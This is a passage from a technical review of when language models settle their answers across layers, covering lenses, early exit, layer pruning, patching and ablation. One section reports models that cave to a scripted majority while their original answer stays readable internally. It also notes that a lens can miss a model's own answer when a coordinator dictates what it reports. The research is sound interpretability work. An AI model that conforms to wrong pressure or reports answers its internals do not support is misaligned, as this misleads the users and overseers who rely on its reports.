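The table captions are also inconsistent. One describes the accuracy columns as means over the layers before the jump and over the layers from the jump onwards. Another describes them as values at two neighbouring layers, yet both tables give the same figures for Qwen on QASC. If the figures are means, accuracy may have risen over several layers rather than all at once. The rank columns are better evidence of a sudden change because their caption clearly refers to neighbouring layers.

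Aravindan and Kejriwal did not remove or alter any layers. They suggest that a system could drop the 14 layers above layer 18 in Llama and stay competitive, but judging by their own table, it would lose 14 to 17 points on three of the datasets.

### Stopping the computation early

If the answer has settled, running the remaining layers wastes time. Early exit tries to save that time, but it needs a rule for when to stop. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses a simple rule for classification tasks. The system reads out a probability p_ℓ(k) for each permitted label k and stops at the first layer where

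max_k p_ℓ(k) > λ,

where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A label that leads with a probability of 0.4 would not stop the computation if λ is 0.8.

In older experiments, stopping early skipped only a few layers. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the final layer's, and stopped once the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities passed a threshold. For a 24-layer GPT-2, they set the threshold so that the early token matched the full model's token 95% of the time. The linear map then skipped 3.3 layers per token (13.8%), while the plain readout skipped 1.4 (5.9%). Choosing an exit for each token worked better than stopping all tokens at the same layer.

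In *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to detect when a model could stop before its last layer, mainly from the top token's probability and its lead over the second most likely token. In sentiment classification with Llama 2 13B, a simple sentence such as "I like Camera A" needed 18 of the 40 layers, and a comparison of two cameras needed about 24.

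The paper's abstract gives an average saving of 17.8%, and up to 43% on sentiment, with less than 1% loss in performance. The full results show larger losses on some tasks. With the 43% saving on sentiment, Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 92.7%. On reading comprehension, it fell from 52.9% to 48.4%. The best result was for Llama 2 7B, which kept its 95% accuracy on sentiment with 36% fewer layers. On MMLU, that model saved only about 10%, and its accuracy tended to keep improving with depth.

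Early exit seems able to skip fewer layers in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an "oracle" that stops at the first layer whose logits have a cosine similarity to the final logits above a threshold. No practical system could know the final logits in advance. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 points.

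| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU (accuracy) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% (0.41 to 0.38) | 2.13% (0.21 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% (0.54 to 0.52) | 0.04% (0.37 to 0.33) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% (0.76 to 0.73) | 0.18% (0.85 to 0.82) |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% (0.24) | 0% (0.53) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% (0.41 to 0.39) | 0.62% (0.54 to 0.51) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% (0.74 to 0.69) | 4.48% (0.61 to 0.57) |

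On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, only Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS could do without more than 1% of their layers. GPT-OSS is one of the newer models, so the decline across generations has at least one exception.

These figures, which Wei and colleagues treat as upper bounds, limit only what this rule can save. Suppose three tokens have final logits of (3, 0, −3) and intermediate logits of (3, −3, 0). The cosine similarity is only 0.5, although the same token ranks first in both. An oracle that stopped once the top token matched the final layer's top token could skip more layers without losing accuracy under greedy decoding.

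Differences in model size and task may explain why Qwen3-4B settles its answers at layer 25 of 36 while the oracle could skip almost nothing in Qwen3-8B. Aravindan and Kejriwal compared four labels at one position, whereas Wei and colleagues had the model generate up to 1,024 tokens, choosing each from the whole vocabulary. A layer that ranks the four labels correctly may therefore still be a poor layer to generate text from.

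Training also seems to move the final prediction to later layers. Wei and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 12B became less similar to the final layer during training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final logits at a later layer than the base version did. But larger models generally had more potential for early exit, so the results for small models may understate that potential.

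### Running the model with fewer layers

Layer pruning removes layers permanently for every token. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a block of layers is removable if it barely changes the vector, because the next layer then receives nearly the same input without it. They measured the change by the angle between the vectors entering and leaving the block:

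d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors)

They removed the block with the smallest d, then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model to repair the join. On MMLU, the accuracy of the Llama 2 models stayed nearly flat until about half of their layers were removed, then dropped to chance. The drop came at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

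This is striking evidence that a model can answer many questions without many of its layers, but it doesn't show that the original model had settled on its answers halfway through. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing the final layer usually changed the vector most, and they advise against removing that layer. When they removed the layers just before it from Llama 2 70B without fine-tuning, accuracy quickly fell to near guessing. Fine-tuning restored it. They infer that fine-tuning repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers are joined and doesn't teach the model new facts, which is plausible because they used so little fine-tuning. Still, the fine-tuned network that gives the answers is no longer the original model.

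The result also depends on the task. Any amount of pruning made Llama 2 70B do worse on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even one or two layers can severely damage long chains of reasoning, which then contain more loops and less self-correction.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed 25% of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers generated by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on classification, but only 63% on tasks that required writing a solution, code or a summary. Retraining all of Llama's weights on GSM8K problems raised its GSM8K accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered to 65.2%, compared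 with 89.4% before pruning.

Removing layers can also harm short answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and tested 200 short arithmetic problems, such as "(7 + 5) − 6", checking whether the correct token still ranked first immediately after "Answer:". In Llama, removing a layer near the middle substantially reduced accuracy, although the model had to produce only one token. Layers that can be removed without lowering scores on a general knowledge test may therefore be essential for arithmetic.

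### Dispensable layers can still change answers

A later layer is dispensable for a token if the model would output the same token without it. A layer can be dispensable even if it could have changed the token. In the earlier example, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 logits after layer 30 and the remaining layers add 1 to that lead, so we could remove them and still get "Paris". But if they had subtracted 3, the output would have been "Rome".

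Early-exit experiments measure how often the later layers leave the top token unchanged. At 95% agreement, the later layers change one token in twenty, but they might have changed some of the other nineteen if the prompt had been slightly different. To test this, researchers have to change what those layers receive or compute, for example by patching.

A layer can contribute to an answer even if removing that layer alone would not change the answer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that nearly all layers seem to matter for the current output token, but that computations in the second half of the network depend little on one another. If several layers each increase the lead of "Paris" over other tokens, removing any one of them may leave "Paris" on top. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that models of different sizes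 underuse their depth, though it describes its logit-lens measures as somewhat unstable.

A layer that isn't needed to predict the current token may still matter for the next one. Removing the layers above 30 removes some of the information that later tokens get through attention, even if the model still answers "Paris".

Small error rates can also add up over a long answer. If each token matches the full model's with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, all of the first 20 tokens match with probability

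0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

This would help explain why written solutions degrade more than single choices. But a changed token is often harmless, and Gromov and colleagues found that pruning affected MMLU scores little even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that how difficult the computation is matters more than how long the output is. HellaSwag results fit this view, since scores fell with any pruning even though the task requires no long output.

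### Deciding by reaching a bound

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a more definite account of when a decision happens. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* defines a decision as a commitment to one proposition or plan among alternatives, and points out that the brain needs a rule for ending deliberation. In the standard drift-diffusion model, as *Post-decision processing in primate prefrontal cortex influences subsequent choices* describes it, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a bound:

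x_t = x_(t−1) + e_t, where e_t has mean k·c and variance 1

Here c is the strength of the stimulus and k is the observer's sensitivity to it. The observer chooses one option when x_t reaches A and the other when it reaches −B. The process ends at either bound, so later evidence does not affect the choice.

The logit lead of "Paris" over "Rome" looks similar, since each layer adds a positive or negative amount to it. Suppose the lead is 0.5, 1.8, 3.2, 2.4 and −0.4 after successive layers. A process that stops at a bound of 3 chooses "Paris" at the third step and never reaches the last two values. An ordinary transformer runs all five layers and outputs "Rome". Nothing in its architecture stops later layers from adding to the vector once a token ranks first or its lead passes some threshold.

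Researchers studying decisions in people and animals look for changes in neural activity that indicate commitment. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* reports that when observers had probably already committed, their brain signals tracked the accumulated evidence less precisely, while the encoding of the stimulus did not decline in the same way. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* estimates the moment of commitment from a change in how a population of neurons behaves. Showing that a transformer has committed to an answer would similarly require evidence of a change in how its later layers respond to information, which a token's top rank alone doesn't provide.

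The timing of the "hard decision" layer also doesn't resemble the crossing of a bound. Stronger evidence reaches a bound sooner. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys judging moving dots responded faster when the motion was stronger, and a model in which they decided at a fixed deadline fitted their behaviour much worse than one with a bound. But Qwen's steepest change came at layer 25 on both everyday questions and graduate-level science. A fixed stage of processing, such as turning a preferred option into a letter, would explain this better than a bound. The comparison is rough because the layer comes from averages over 100 questions, and individual questions could vary.

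Human decisions are not always final either. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets to report the direction of moving dots. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, but some people still switched targets mid-movement, more often from the wrong one to the right one, apparently because they were still processing evidence they had already seen. *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed of subsequent changes of mind* also describes evidence accumulation that continues after an initial decision and can reverse it.

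In the handle experiment, the first decision has an effect that doesn't depend on any readout, because the hand starts to move. Nothing comparable happens at layer 30 of an ordinary transformer, so a token that leads there and loses later is not the same kind of change of mind.

By contrast, a model with a working exit rule can decide its answer before the last layer. Suppose the exit threshold λ is 0.8, and "Paris" first ranks top at layer 20 with a probability of 0.3, then passes 0.8 at layer 30. The system stops at layer 30 and outputs "Paris". This is a decision in a clear sense, since the layers that might have changed the answer never run. The first top rank at layer 20 is not a decision, because the layers after it still run and could change the answer. The decision also depends on the rule as well as the model, because an engineer who raised λ to 0.9 could move the decision to a later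 layer, or change the answer, without altering the model's weights.

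## Whether a readable answer is the one the model uses

An ordinary transformer runs all of its layers, so a "Paris" that ranks first at layer 20 affects the answer only if later layers use it. Readings alone can't test this assumption, called the use premise, so researchers have to change the vector at that layer and check whether the answer changes.

### Present but unused

Probes have the same limitation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

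*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final vector contains Z. The model's logits for the answers 0 and 1 are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The model therefore always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, even though Z can be read from the second logit.

Something similar happens in trained models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong value out of about 50 candidates, and trained a linear probe on the last layer's vectors. In one setting, the probe found the right value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

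A probe can read an answer that the model doesn't use because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, the two can read the vector along different directions. The probe learns its direction from the correct labels. The model's choice between two answers depends only on the vector's component along the difference between their unembedding rows, and the vector may separate the answers along some other direction.

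The logit lens avoids this problem because it uses the model's own unembedding rows. But the later layers might add so much to the score of "Paris" that the early component makes no difference, so the lens reading doesn't show that the model uses that component.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests whether small models that process nested brackets use the information that can be read from their vectors. To close the brackets correctly, a model must track the most recent bracket that is still open. Its vectors also encode how deeply the brackets are nested and how far apart they are in the nesting structure. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroyed it.

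The paper concludes that the model uses only the most recent open bracket. This is probably right, but the comparison is uneven because one intervention removes directions from a vector and the other cuts a connection between positions.

### How patching, swaps and ablation work

Activation patching needs two prompts that line up token by token, such as one that asks for the capital of Russia and one that asks for the capital of Japan. A researcher then does the following:

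1. Run the model on the Japan prompt and store the cell at "Japan" after layer 10.
2. Run it on the Russia prompt, and after layer 10 replace the cell at "Russia" with the stored one.
3. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

If the answer is "Tokyo", the new cell was sufficient to produce it in a run where all the other cells at that layer came from the Russia prompt. The original cell was also necessary for "Moscow", at least with this replacement, because the rest of the grid did not produce that answer without it. However, patching replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't identify which part mattered.

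The effect can also be partial. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, measure it by the logit difference LD between two answers. With "base" for the run that receives the patch and "source" for the run that supplies it,

effect = [LD(patched) − LD(base)] / [LD(source) − LD(base)].

Suppose "Moscow" leads "Tokyo" by 3 in the base run and trails by 4 in the source run. If it trails by 0.5 after the patch, the effect is (−0.5 − 3) / (−4 − 3) = 0.5. The output has changed to "Tokyo", although the patch produced only half of the difference between the two runs.

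A direction swap changes only part of the cell. *MicroLens* takes a direction d_o for the old word and d_n for the new word, both of length 1, and computes

h′ = h − (h · d_o) d_o + s |h · d_o| d_n.

Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for "Russia", the second for "Japan" and the third for everything else. With strength s = 2, the swap turns (3, 1, 5) into (0, 7, 5). If the model's answer changes, the part of the cell along these directions can control the answer. If the answer stays the same, either the model doesn't use the word at that cell, or it uses the word along a different direction.

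Ablation removes a direction without adding anything:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d.

Setting α = 1 reduces the component along d to zero, which tests whether the answer depends on it. If the answer changes, it depended on that component, provided the edit did not disrupt something else. If the answer stays the same, another cell or a later layer may have supplied the same information.

These tests need controls, and *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) illustrates the usual ones. The researchers used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch and tested those layers on 512 others, so they could not pick whichever layer happened to work best on the test questions. They patched in both directions between conditions. They also replaced cells with their own values, which should have no effect, and added random vectors of the same size as the real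 change.

### "Texas" is readable at two positions

*MicroLens* applies these methods to Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model correctly answers 25 of 46 such questions about American cities and 30 of 51 similar questions about countries. The experiments use only the questions it answers correctly.

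On the Dallas prompt, the J-lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at the city token from layer 6. At the last token, "is", "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23 and ranks first at layer 25. From these readings alone, a researcher might conclude that the model uses "Texas" at both positions.

Swaps at the city token reliably change the answer. Replacing the state with another at layer 21, using J-lens directions and a strength of 4, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs (95% confidence interval 82–100%). For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" made the model output "Sacramento". On the country questions, the equivalent swap at layer 18 worked in 98% of pairs.

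Copying the whole cell from a prompt about another city worked about as often, and random edits never worked. Swapping the directions for two city names, such as "Dallas" and "Oakland", worked in only 65% of American pairs, so the answer depends more on the state in that cell than on the city's name.

The choice of direction matters here too. With the logit lens's directions, swaps at the city token produced the new capital in only 38% of American pairs and 25% of country pairs. A researcher using only those directions could have concluded that the model mostly does not use the state.

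Swapping the hidden state at the last token, by contrast, gave the new capital in at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of country pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the swap made the model output "California". *MicroLens* concludes that the model computes the capital from the hidden state at the city token, not the one at the last token.

The evidence for the city token is strong, but the evidence against the last token is weaker. In the upper layers, a word's J-lens direction becomes more like its unembedding row, with the average cosine rising from 0.51 at layer 27 to 0.79 at layer 33, so adding "California" there raises the score of "California" itself. This could produce the wrong output even if the later layers also used the state to find a capital.

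Swaps can also fail on words the model uses. On antonym and translation prompts, swapping the word in the question succeeded at most 7% of the time with either lens's directions, while copying the whole cell succeeded 80–88% of the time. *MicroLens* attributes these failures to the J-lens, which did not rank those words highly at their own positions. But this can't explain the failure at the last token of the Dallas prompt, where "Texas" did rank first, so the paper's conclusion is still more likely.

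### Control before readability

Copying whole cells shows at which layer the answer stops depending on the city token's cell and starts depending on the last token's. When *MicroLens* copied the city token's cell from an Oakland prompt into the Dallas run, the answer changed only if the copy came at layer 24 or below. Copying the last token's cell changed the answer only from layer 25 onwards.

The two results are consistent because the prompts differ only in the city, and only one token follows it. At each layer, only two cells differ between the runs, so the information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland must be in one or both of them. Between layers 24 and 25, the last token has received enough information from the city token to determine the answer alone.

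We can compare this with the J-lens readings at the last token of the Dallas prompt:

| Layer | Top word under the J-lens | Effect of copying in the Oakland cell |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Washington | None |
| 25 | Texas | Answer changes |
| 26–30 | Dallas | Answer changes |
| 31–33 | Austin | Answer changes |

By layer 25, the last token's cell determines whether the model outputs "Austin" or "Sacramento", but the lens ranks a different word first until layer 31, where "Austin" takes the top rank. Using the emergence layer to date the decision would therefore place it six layers after the city token's cell had stopped affecting the answer.

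The size of this lag depends on the criterion. "Austin" enters the J-lens's top five at layer 26, only one layer after the handoff. Across all the American questions, the capital enters the top five at a median layer of 27. The six-layer gap also comes from a single prompt.

At layer 25, the cell might contain "Austin", or it might contain only the state and the fact that the prompt asks for a capital, with later layers retrieving the city. The copy does not distinguish between these possibilities. In the second case, the cell has causal control of the answer before the model retrieves it, so "decided" could refer to either the control or the retrieval.

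On simpler questions about a country's capital, the handoff came slightly earlier. Copying Japan's cell over Russia's changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but from layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow".

A readable answer can also determine the output from an early layer if a researcher inserts it. In the same experiments, adding another capital's unembedding direction to the last token's cell made that capital the output for at least 90% of items from layer 7 on. A strong enough "Tokyo" added at layer 7 can therefore persist through 27 more layers. However, the added vector was as long as the cell itself, so this doesn't show that the much weaker components in an ordinary run also determine the output.

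### Answers that are readable before any written reasoning

An answer can be readable many tokens, as well as many layers, before the model outputs it. *MicroLens* asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions and told it to reason step by step. The cells above the question cannot contain anything from the reasoning that follows, so if the answer ranks first in one of them, the model must have reached it from the question alone.

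In one question, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located. "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark from layer 25 under the J-lens and from layer 27 under the logit lens, before the model had written "Australia".

For the 258 questions that the model answered correctly, the study counted how often the answer ranked first in any cell before the first reasoning token:

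| Type of question | Correct answers | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Two connected facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

The right answer could rank first by chance, since the test counts any layer at any position. To check for this, the study applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer for each question. For the first three types, the wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of cases, so neither chance nor a general preference for words of the right kind explains the results. On the ordering puzzles, the wrong answer ranked first in 16–20% of cases, more often than the right answer, so the model seems to work these out only as it writes.

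For the other questions, the written reasoning could still affect the final answer, even though the answer appears early. The study did not edit any cells in this experiment, and *MicroLens* states that the experiment does not show that the model uses the early answer. The model could retrieve "Canberra" at the question mark and then work it out again from the written word "Australia". To test whether the model uses the early answer, *MicroLens* proposes swapping the answer in the question's cells and seeing whether the reasoning or the final answer changes.

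### Choosing an option before its letter is readable

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared patching with vocabulary readings on multiple-choice questions. In its simplest task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled A to D. The model only has to find the right colour and output its letter.

For the patching, they prepared versions of each question with the options in different orders, so the right letter might be A in one and B in another. They then copied the last token's cell from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time, using only cases where the model answered both versions correctly.

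In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 was the first layer from which copying a cell changed the predicted letter, and the later layers did not undo the change. Most of this effect came from attention, specifically from a single head. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, a much harder test, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects there.

Under the logit lens, the predicted letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers after the patch first changed the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model may need a few layers to turn the information in the cell into a higher score for the letter. The layer with the largest rise is not the emergence layer, so this comparison is less direct than the one on the Dallas prompt, but it shows the same order, with the patch changing the answer before the letter becomes readable.

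Another patch kept the right option in the same place but changed the labels from letters to the numbers 1 to 4. The key layer moved from 24 to 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, the model would have chosen "the second option" five layers before it chose "B".

This adds some support to the idea that the sudden jump in Qwen3-4B happens where the model converts its chosen option into a letter, although the two studies used different models.

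With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the readings can be misleading for several layers. Olmo at first gives noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which are not labels in the prompt, then switches abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29. Patching from these prompts also promotes the new label decisively only from layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, switches at layer 23.

### Patching always finds a switching layer

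If two prompts end in the same token, the last position starts from the same embedding in both runs, so patching its vector before layer 1 changes nothing. After the last layer, the patched vector is the source run's final vector, so the output must be the source run's answer. The answer therefore has to change somewhere between these two points.

The existence of a switching layer is therefore not evidence of a decision, though its location and the abruptness of the change are informative.

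Bhattacharyya and Wein's work is an example of both the method and a mistake that this argument reveals. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one conjunction. "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" calls for "able", while the same sentence with "yet" instead of "so" calls for "unable". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they patched between the two versions at the conjunction and at the last token.

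In Llama, patches at "so" or "yet" affected the answer in the early and middle layers but not in later ones. Replacing the last token's whole state flipped the answer at about layer 15 of 32. As in the Dallas example, the answer depends on an earlier token at first and on the last token in later layers.

Bhattacharyya and Wein infer from this that the layers above the middle are passive, and that swapping their activations cannot reverse the output. This fits their experiment in which replacing only the attention output of a single higher layer never permanently changed the answer. But the claim cannot be true of the last token's whole state, because replacing that state after the last layer must give the other answer. The evidence shows only that no single late layer's attention output determines the answer.

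The analysis of individual layers also shows how a constant bias toward one answer could look like an early decision. In Llama, the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whether or not it was correct, while those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favoured "able". If this bias put "unable" ahead after layer 3, its lead would not depend on the sentence.

### Readable content when the output goes the other way

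*Silent Dissent* tests whether readable content always determines the answer, using models that give in to a majority. If it does, that content should disappear when the model gives a different answer. A model first completes a two-step factual statement, such as one about which country contains a person's birthplace. Nobody in the conversation names the intermediate entity, in this case the city. Three scripted participants then give the same wrong answer, and the model answers again.

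The researchers applied the J-lens at the position where the second answer begins. They measured how often the original intermediate entity ranked among the top 100 tokens in a chosen set of layers, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. Among models that had given in, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the logit lens, the difference was at most 0.06.

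So in three of the four models, an intermediate step towards the original answer often stays readable while the model outputs something else. This readability is much weaker than ranking first. Counting only the top ten tokens reduced the difference to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others.

The model can work out the original entity again from the question, without carrying it over from its earlier answer, even while it outputs the majority's answer. When the researchers hid the earlier answer, models that gave in to the majority still had the original entity in the top 100 more often than the control, by 0.25 to 0.43, and this time Llama did too.

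To test whether this content could still affect the output, they added more of the entity's J-lens direction to the last token's cell. At the best strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding an unrelated entity's direction restored it in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. In Gemma and Llama, adding the original entity's direction had essentially no effect.

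The researchers call these results exploratory, since they chose the best strength after running the test, and the confidence intervals for Qwen3.6-27B meet. Because the test adds to the entity signal already present, it shows that the two Qwen models can get from the entity to the original answer, but not that the original signal was influencing the output. Gemma's result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the entity, because testing one direction at one position may miss the way Gemma uses it.

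A lens can also fail to show an answer that the model has. In an earlier experiment in the same project, a coordinator told a model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The researchers knew that the reported and preferred letters differed, but at a layer they had fixed in advance, the lens did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases. Not finding an answer with a lens is therefore poor evidence that the model has dropped it.

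### Removing the answer's direction

Ablation tests whether the model needs the readable answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began by tracking the correct answer's probability across layers with the logit lens. The probability was close to chance in the early layers, rose through the middle and often increased sharply near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise usually came in the last 13% of layers, about four of 32.

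They then removed the answer token's unembedding direction from the last token's cell at one of four depths and let the model generate a new response. The table gives the share of responses that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The "R1" models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained to reason like the larger model DeepSeek-R1. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, ProsQA tests planning, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

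| Model and task | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93% (7B) or 97% (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| R1 32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| R1 32B, MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| R1 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The 55% result suggests that the answer's direction matters most in the late layers, which fits the lens readings. But on MATH-500, the same model was most sensitive halfway through its layers, and on GPQA-Diamond no model's rate exceeded 10% at any depth. The 32B results also come from 20 questions per task, so 55% is 11 questions.

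The strength of the intervention is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues tried α = 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported the value that changed the answer's probability most. Only α = 1 removes the component. If the component is 2, α = 3 turns it into −4 and α = 10 turns it into −18. At those strengths the edit pushes against the answer, so a changed response doesn't show that the model needed the original component.

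High strengths can also damage the output more generally. In some ProsQA examples, an α of 5 or 10 made the model repeat fragments of the answer token, so the response was wrong because the text was no longer coherent. In another example, the model kept its sentence structure and only cut short the invented words that could serve as answers, which looks more like a specific effect. The results support some causal role for the answer's direction, but they don't measure how much the model depends on it in an ordinary run.

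### Objections to interventions

One objection is that interventions put the model into states that no real text produces. After the Oakland cell replaces the last token's cell in the Dallas run, the grid combines two prompts that never occur together. A swap at strength 4 goes further by adding four times as much of the new word as there was of the old one. The model's response might show how it handles unusual states rather than how it ordinarily reaches an answer.

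The best reply is that the outputs are specific. Disruption might stop the model from outputting "Austin", but it would not explain why the model outputs "Sacramento" when the edit introduces California, or why it matches other states with their capitals just as well. Random edits did not produce these matches. Copying the whole city cell that the model had produced on a real prompt worked about as often as the strong swap. On the questions about a country's capital, swaps at strength 2 moved the cell by only 1–5% of its length, and when they failed, the model generally kept its original answer. The objection is stronger for the ablation study, where the model output repeated fragments, as we would expect from a disrupted model.

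The result also depends on the contrast prompt, because patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In Olmo, patching points to layer 24 when the order of the options is changed and to layer 29 when the labels are changed. If *MicroLens* had compared the capital of a state with its largest city, the two runs would have differed at "capital" instead of "Dallas", and the handoff might have come at another layer.

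This objection rules out an unqualified claim to have found the layer where the model decides, but not the narrower claim that the choice between two specified answers depends on a particular cell at a particular layer. Researchers can also try several contrasts, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, and learn from how the results differ.

Other layers may compensate for an edit, which is called self-repair. If a researcher removes "Paris" at layer 30 and layer 35 supplies it again, the output stays the same, even though the model would normally have used the "Paris" from layer 30. Self-repair could explain why removing nesting depth from the bracket models had only a small effect.

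Compensation makes null results hard to interpret but does not undermine positive ones. When a patch changes "Austin" to "Sacramento", the other layers evidently did not restore the original answer. To make a null result more convincing, researchers can simultaneously edit every cell where the answer is readable. For the answers that rank first before the model writes any reasoning, this could mean editing several positions in the question, because editing only one might leave another copy for the model to use.

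## Answers that arrive, change or disappear in the late layers

Even when researchers don't intervene in a run, the last few layers can change the readout. Another token can overtake a correct token that was leading, or the correct token can remain far from the top until just before the output. The ranking can also stay the same while the probabilities change. These cases challenge different parts of the argument that a model has decided its answer once the correct token ranks first.

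### Misleading examples in the prompt

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, including mistaken ones. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before asking them to classify a new item. In the misleading version, the labels were consistently wrong; every vegetable might be labelled "sport", for example.

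With 40 misleading examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. It was copying the false pattern rather than just guessing. On tasks with more than two labels, adding examples doubled how often it chose the label that fitted the pattern.

Under the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples in the prompt were correct or misleading. In GPT-J, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, then rose with correct examples and fell with misleading ones. With misleading examples, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better accuracy than the full model on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama 2 7B after layer 19 did so on all 14.

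The researchers then removed only some of the late components. The table gives the average accuracy (in percent) with misleading examples. Standard errors are about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

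Removing only the attention in GPT-J's late layers improved accuracy as much as removing those layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues attribute the errors to "false induction heads", attention heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their false labels. Given "beet", such a head attends to the false label "sport" that follows earlier vegetables. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and barely affected prompts with correct examples.

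The evidence for the general claim about attention comes mainly from GPT-J, since no removal changed GPT-NeoX's accuracy by more than a standard error. But where the effect occurs, it violates both persistence and closure. The correct label loses its lead because late attention still reads from other positions.

In a two-way task, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median over the dataset, even if the other label was more probable. This corrects for a model's general preference for one label, but it doesn't measure whether the right label ranked top. By this measure, at least 10% of GPT-J's answers were correct after layer 16 but wrong at the final layer.

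Belrose and colleagues, who developed the tuned lens, later extended this work to detect prompt injection, where text given to a model contains hostile instructions. More recent studies have looked for late suppression in prompts without misleading examples.

### A forbidden word that rises and then falls

A late reversal can also follow the user's instructions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. Under greedy decoding, the model still used the word on a quarter of the prompts.

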